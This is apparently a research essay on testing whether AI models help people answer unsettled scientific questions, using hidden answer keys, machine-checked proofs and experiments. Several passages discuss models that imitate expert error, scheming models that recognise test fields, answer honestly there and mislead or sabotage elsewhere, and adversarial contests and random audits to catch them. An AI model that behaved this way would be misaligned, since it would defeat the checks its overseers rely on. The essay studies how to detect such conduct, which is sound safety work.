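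Counting wins also hides how much the benefit varies. If the method gains 12, 9, 15, 3 and 11 percentage points in the five fields, the average gain is 10. In a sixth field of the same kind, the result could plausibly range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 24. Even with 20 fields and the same spread, the range would be a gain of about 0 to 20 points. The field researchers care about may also differ in kind from those tested.

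### Settled questions may be different

Experts may have settled some questions because the answers were easy to check. A string theorist can often derive a result in two ways and compare them, but nobody can check in this way whether a training method will keep a future model honest. A method that works by finding such cross-checks might do well in every test field and still fail on questions that have none.

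Radhakrishnan suggests that people have simply worked longer on cryptography. That is a partial answer, but it doesn't show that most unsettled questions are open only because people haven't worked on them enough. Researchers could compare questions that experts settled in a week with questions they argued about for years. If the method helps much less with the second group, it will probably help even less with questions that are still open.

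The model will probably also be wrong more often on open questions. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems in First Proof's third batch, but only two of the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* within the set budget. The rate fell partly because *FrontierMath Erdős* selected unusually hard problems and required proofs that a computer could check.

Suppose participants accept 90% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, 91% of the answers they accept will be right. If it is right 3% of the time, only 12% will be. To bring that 12% up to about 90%, participants could accept only three of every 1,000 wrong answers. Researchers who report the two acceptance rates separately can repeat this calculation for any level of model accuracy, assuming those rates stay the same.

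### What experts believe and what is true

A hidden answer key can't distinguish a model that reports what experts would believe from one that reports the truth, as long as the experts are right. When they are wrong, the model that imitates them scores higher. If the experts got five of a key's 100 answers wrong, a perfect imitator will score 100%, while a model that always tells the truth will score 95%.

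Developers could create such an imitator by accident if they trained a model on settled answers from many fields. It would still do well in new fields where experts knew the answers, so testing it in more such fields would not expose it.

According to the string theory proposal, this is less of a concern when researchers use the answers only to choose a method. Picking the best of five methods takes at most 2.3 bits of information from the answer key (log₂ 5), while 10,000 yes-or-no training labels can supply up to 10,000 bits, so a model can learn much more about experts' mistakes from the labels.

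Researchers could also look for questions on which the two models would disagree. The most useful would be about finished but unreleased results that contradict what most specialists believe. Researchers would compare these with equally difficult questions about results that confirm the prevailing view. A model that did well only on the confirming results would probably be repeating expert opinion. But a model that predicted what the best-informed experts would conclude after seeing the new result would still pass this test.

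Models can contradict experts and be right. When Astra disagreed with some contributors' answers in TheoPhysEval, the contributors found errors in their own work. Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

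A computer checked that proof, so Astra could not have succeeded by telling people what they expected to hear. Its success is good evidence that it can do more than repeat expert opinion, but much weaker evidence about what it would say if a person were the only judge.

### Models that recognise the test

A model could also answer honestly on test questions and mislead people elsewhere. Radhakrishnan concedes that a scheming model, one that deliberately works against its developers, could probably recognise the test fields. The same concession appears in the string theory proposal.

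For this case, Radhakrishnan describes a contest between two teams. One team submits a method for supervising the model, and the other makes copies of the model that try to defeat the method. The first team must then show that the method still works on those copies. The contest may be too harsh on methods that examine a model's internals, because the attackers would have to be allowed to shape those internals in ways a real scheming model might not be able to. One commenter expected that some methods, like debate, could pass, but that training on weak labels never would.

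Researchers could also make the checks harder to predict. They could ask 200 questions that nobody has answered but that a laboratory could settle at some expense, then choose 20 at random to check after the model has replied. If the model had sabotaged ten answers, the sample would include at least one of them 66% of the time. A wrong answer could be a mistake rather than sabotage, so researchers would need to compare the error rate with the rate on similar hidden-answer questions. Random checks don't help with questions that no laboratory can settle.

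### Choosing questions and forming concepts

By the time scientists have a question with one checkable answer, they have already done much of the work. Chandra and colleagues had the impression from experience, which they could not quantify, that AI agents suggesting physics problems dwell on details people may find uninteresting. The agents also seemed poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is still interesting. Like tests with hidden expert answers, *FrontierMath Erdős* measures how well models solve problems but not how well they find them.

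Researchers could test part of this skill with hidden answers. A group that has finished a project could list five directions it considered at the start, and participants would use a model to predict which one succeeded. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The scoring would be imperfect, because a direction the group abandoned might have worked for another group.

#### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

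People may also need to learn new concepts from a model. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself. The participants were four grandmasters, including former and current world champions, so no human expert could have supplied an answer key.

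AlphaZero looks ahead through many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuations it preferred with those it rejected, and searched its internal activity for patterns that were stronger in the preferred ones. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, but kept only those that an earlier version of the program could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. These filters removed more than 97% of the candidates.

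The experiment with the grandmasters had three stages:

1. Each player tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts.
2. The player studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same positions, without any explanation in words.
3. The player tried new positions that used the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
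| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One position shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king less protected, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen and still come out ahead.

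The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because counts like these imply at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

What the players learned is also unclear. They may simply have started looking for stranger moves. The researchers found that lessons on one concept taught the earlier version of AlphaZero better than lessons on random positions did, but they did not run this comparison with the grandmasters. Like many chatbot users, the players also rejected right answers they had seen. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's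 move in their notes on the new positions but then chose another.

The study suggests that the best human experts can learn something from a model that none of them knew. But it counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and there was good reason to trust those moves because the program had proved its strength in games. A model that proposed a new concept in string theory would have no such record.

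### Checking an answer nobody had

People can sometimes check an answer that no expert knew beforehand. These checks can show whether a method that works on hidden answers still works on open questions.

#### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a response to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. Lean would reject a vague appeal to "standard arguments", like those the First Proof referees found.

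People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The Erdős–Straus conjecture is an open problem about fractions. It says that for every whole number n above 2, there are three different positive whole numbers x, y and z with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

Suppose somebody wrote this in Lean using whole-number division, which rounds down. For every n above 4, 4/n would become 0, as would 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so x = 2, y = 3, z = 4 would always solve the equation. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't prove the claim for fractions. A participant who knew no number theory could catch the mistake by asking for the solution when n = 5 and checking it with a calculator, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is 13/12, not 4/5.

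A proof can also rely on an unproved assumption or tamper with a definition. Epoch AI guards against this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by running each submission through a separate checker, which compares the submission's statement with a trusted copy and rejects extra assumptions. People then have to trust only the kernel, the checker and the isolated environment it runs in. They still have to work out whether the result matters and what ideas the proof contains.

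#### Tao's criticisms and FrontierMath Erdős

Terence Tao argued in a 2026 lecture that most evidence about AI and open problems did not come from controlled experiments. *FrontierMath Erdős* lists four of Tao's criticisms:

- Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost.
- Mathematicians may have guided the model, and readers can't tell how much.
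- Much of a solution may already have been in the literature.

Epoch AI added a fifth, that nobody had compared different models on the same problems. So it gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Astra solved two, at an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, and the other models solved none. Less systematic attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five, for more than $220,000 in computing.

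By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

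Publishing that total largely answers Tao's first criticism. The release partly answers the second by giving an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. The third remains mostly unanswered, because only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them.

According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in those proofs matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, together 2.4% of the 722 released, but readers can't have found every error in that time.

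Checking a statement can be far easier than checking its proof. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's library, so a mathematician can check it quickly without reading the proof. By contrast, the paper on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new papers from the release, so anyone checking it by hand would have to check those as well.

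#### Two amateurs and two kinds of answer

Someone who can't follow the mathematics may still be able to check an answer, as Niedbala Giraudin (2026) showed in *A counterexample to a conjecture of Thakur on Carlitz-Wieferich primes*. The author, who had no formal mathematical training, used Claude Opus 4.8 through an ordinary paid account and set the direction and the criteria for choosing a problem. Claude suggested specific problems, supplied the mathematical knowledge, and designed and ran the calculations.

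The conjecture is about polynomials that, like prime numbers, can't be factored. In 2015, Dinesh Thakur suggested that a rare kind of these polynomials always has a degree (its highest power) that is a multiple of p, the odd prime on which the arithmetic is based. Two mathematicians who later ran extensive computations believed this too. The counterexample, with p = 19 and degree 5, was one of about 3 × 10¹⁸ candidates, far too many to search one by one.

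Niedbala Giraudin could not judge Claude's reasoning but could test the polynomial, because a short program confirms in seconds that it can't be factored and belongs to the rare kind. The author repeated the calculation in several independent software packages and checked whether the programs could tell a known example from ordinary polynomials. Thakur then confirmed the result in another package.

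Testing the programs on known cases is a small version of the hidden-answer idea, because it gives someone who can't read the mathematics a reason to trust the check. The paper's claim that no counterexample has degree 4, however, depends on a general proof in a companion paper, and no similar calculation can confirm it.

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, got a general proof from a model and had a harder time checking it. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt about Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The reply "looked like a right solution", so Price sent it to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate, who recognized that it was special and told experts.

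According to the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, the raw proof was poorly written, and an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened it. The model had used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had applied to this kind of problem. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that later turned the proof into 3,988 lines of Lean code.

Price got the model to state something no expert knew, but had no good way to tell whether it was true. Elicitation in a hidden-answer test requires both getting the answer and recognizing that it is right, so Price did only half of it. Neither case shows how often amateurs succeed, because the news rarely covers those who accept false proofs.

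#### Computation and experiments

Computers can check calculations in physics too, but with similar limits. A participant could have a program substitute the answer to the black-string problem back into the equations. This would catch an error in solving them, but it would miss the mistake made by two agents with web access, which started from equations for the wrong number of dimensions.

The checking program may be faulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that another set of open problems, which relies on specially written checkers, dropped two problems in July 2026 because the checkers might not recognise correct solutions.

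In chemistry, the best check is often to run the reaction. If participants and a model make 1,000 predictions about new reactions, a laboratory could test a random 50 of them. If half were right, the estimated accuracy would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. Researchers could then compare this accuracy with the participants' score on hidden measurements. A fall from 80% on the hidden measurements to 50% on the new reactions would be clear evidence that the method worked less well on the new reactions.

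| Check | What it can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine-checked proof** | Whether the formal statement is true | Whether that statement matches the question |
| **Computation** | Whether an answer meets the conditions in the program | Whether those are the right conditions |
| **Experiment** | Whether a prediction comes true in the laboratory | Whether the explanation behind it is right |

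#### Testing people on open questions

Researchers could use these checks to test participants on questions that no expert has answered. They could take 200 open conjectures that already have carefully reviewed Lean statements, then ask a model to say whether each is true or false and argue for its answer in ordinary language. Participants would question the model and estimate how likely its verdict was to be right. Whenever someone produced a machine-checked proof or disproof of a conjecture, the researchers could score the participants' estimates for it.

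If a quarter of the conjectures were settled within a few months, as happened with *FrontierMath Erdős*, the researchers would have 50 scored questions. They could check whether a method that beat ordinary chat on hidden answers also beat it on questions nobody could answer at the time. They could also look separately at the conjectures that specialists had expected to go the other way, since a model that repeats expert opinion would get those wrong. The 50 would probably be easier than the other 150, so a good result might not hold for the hardest questions.
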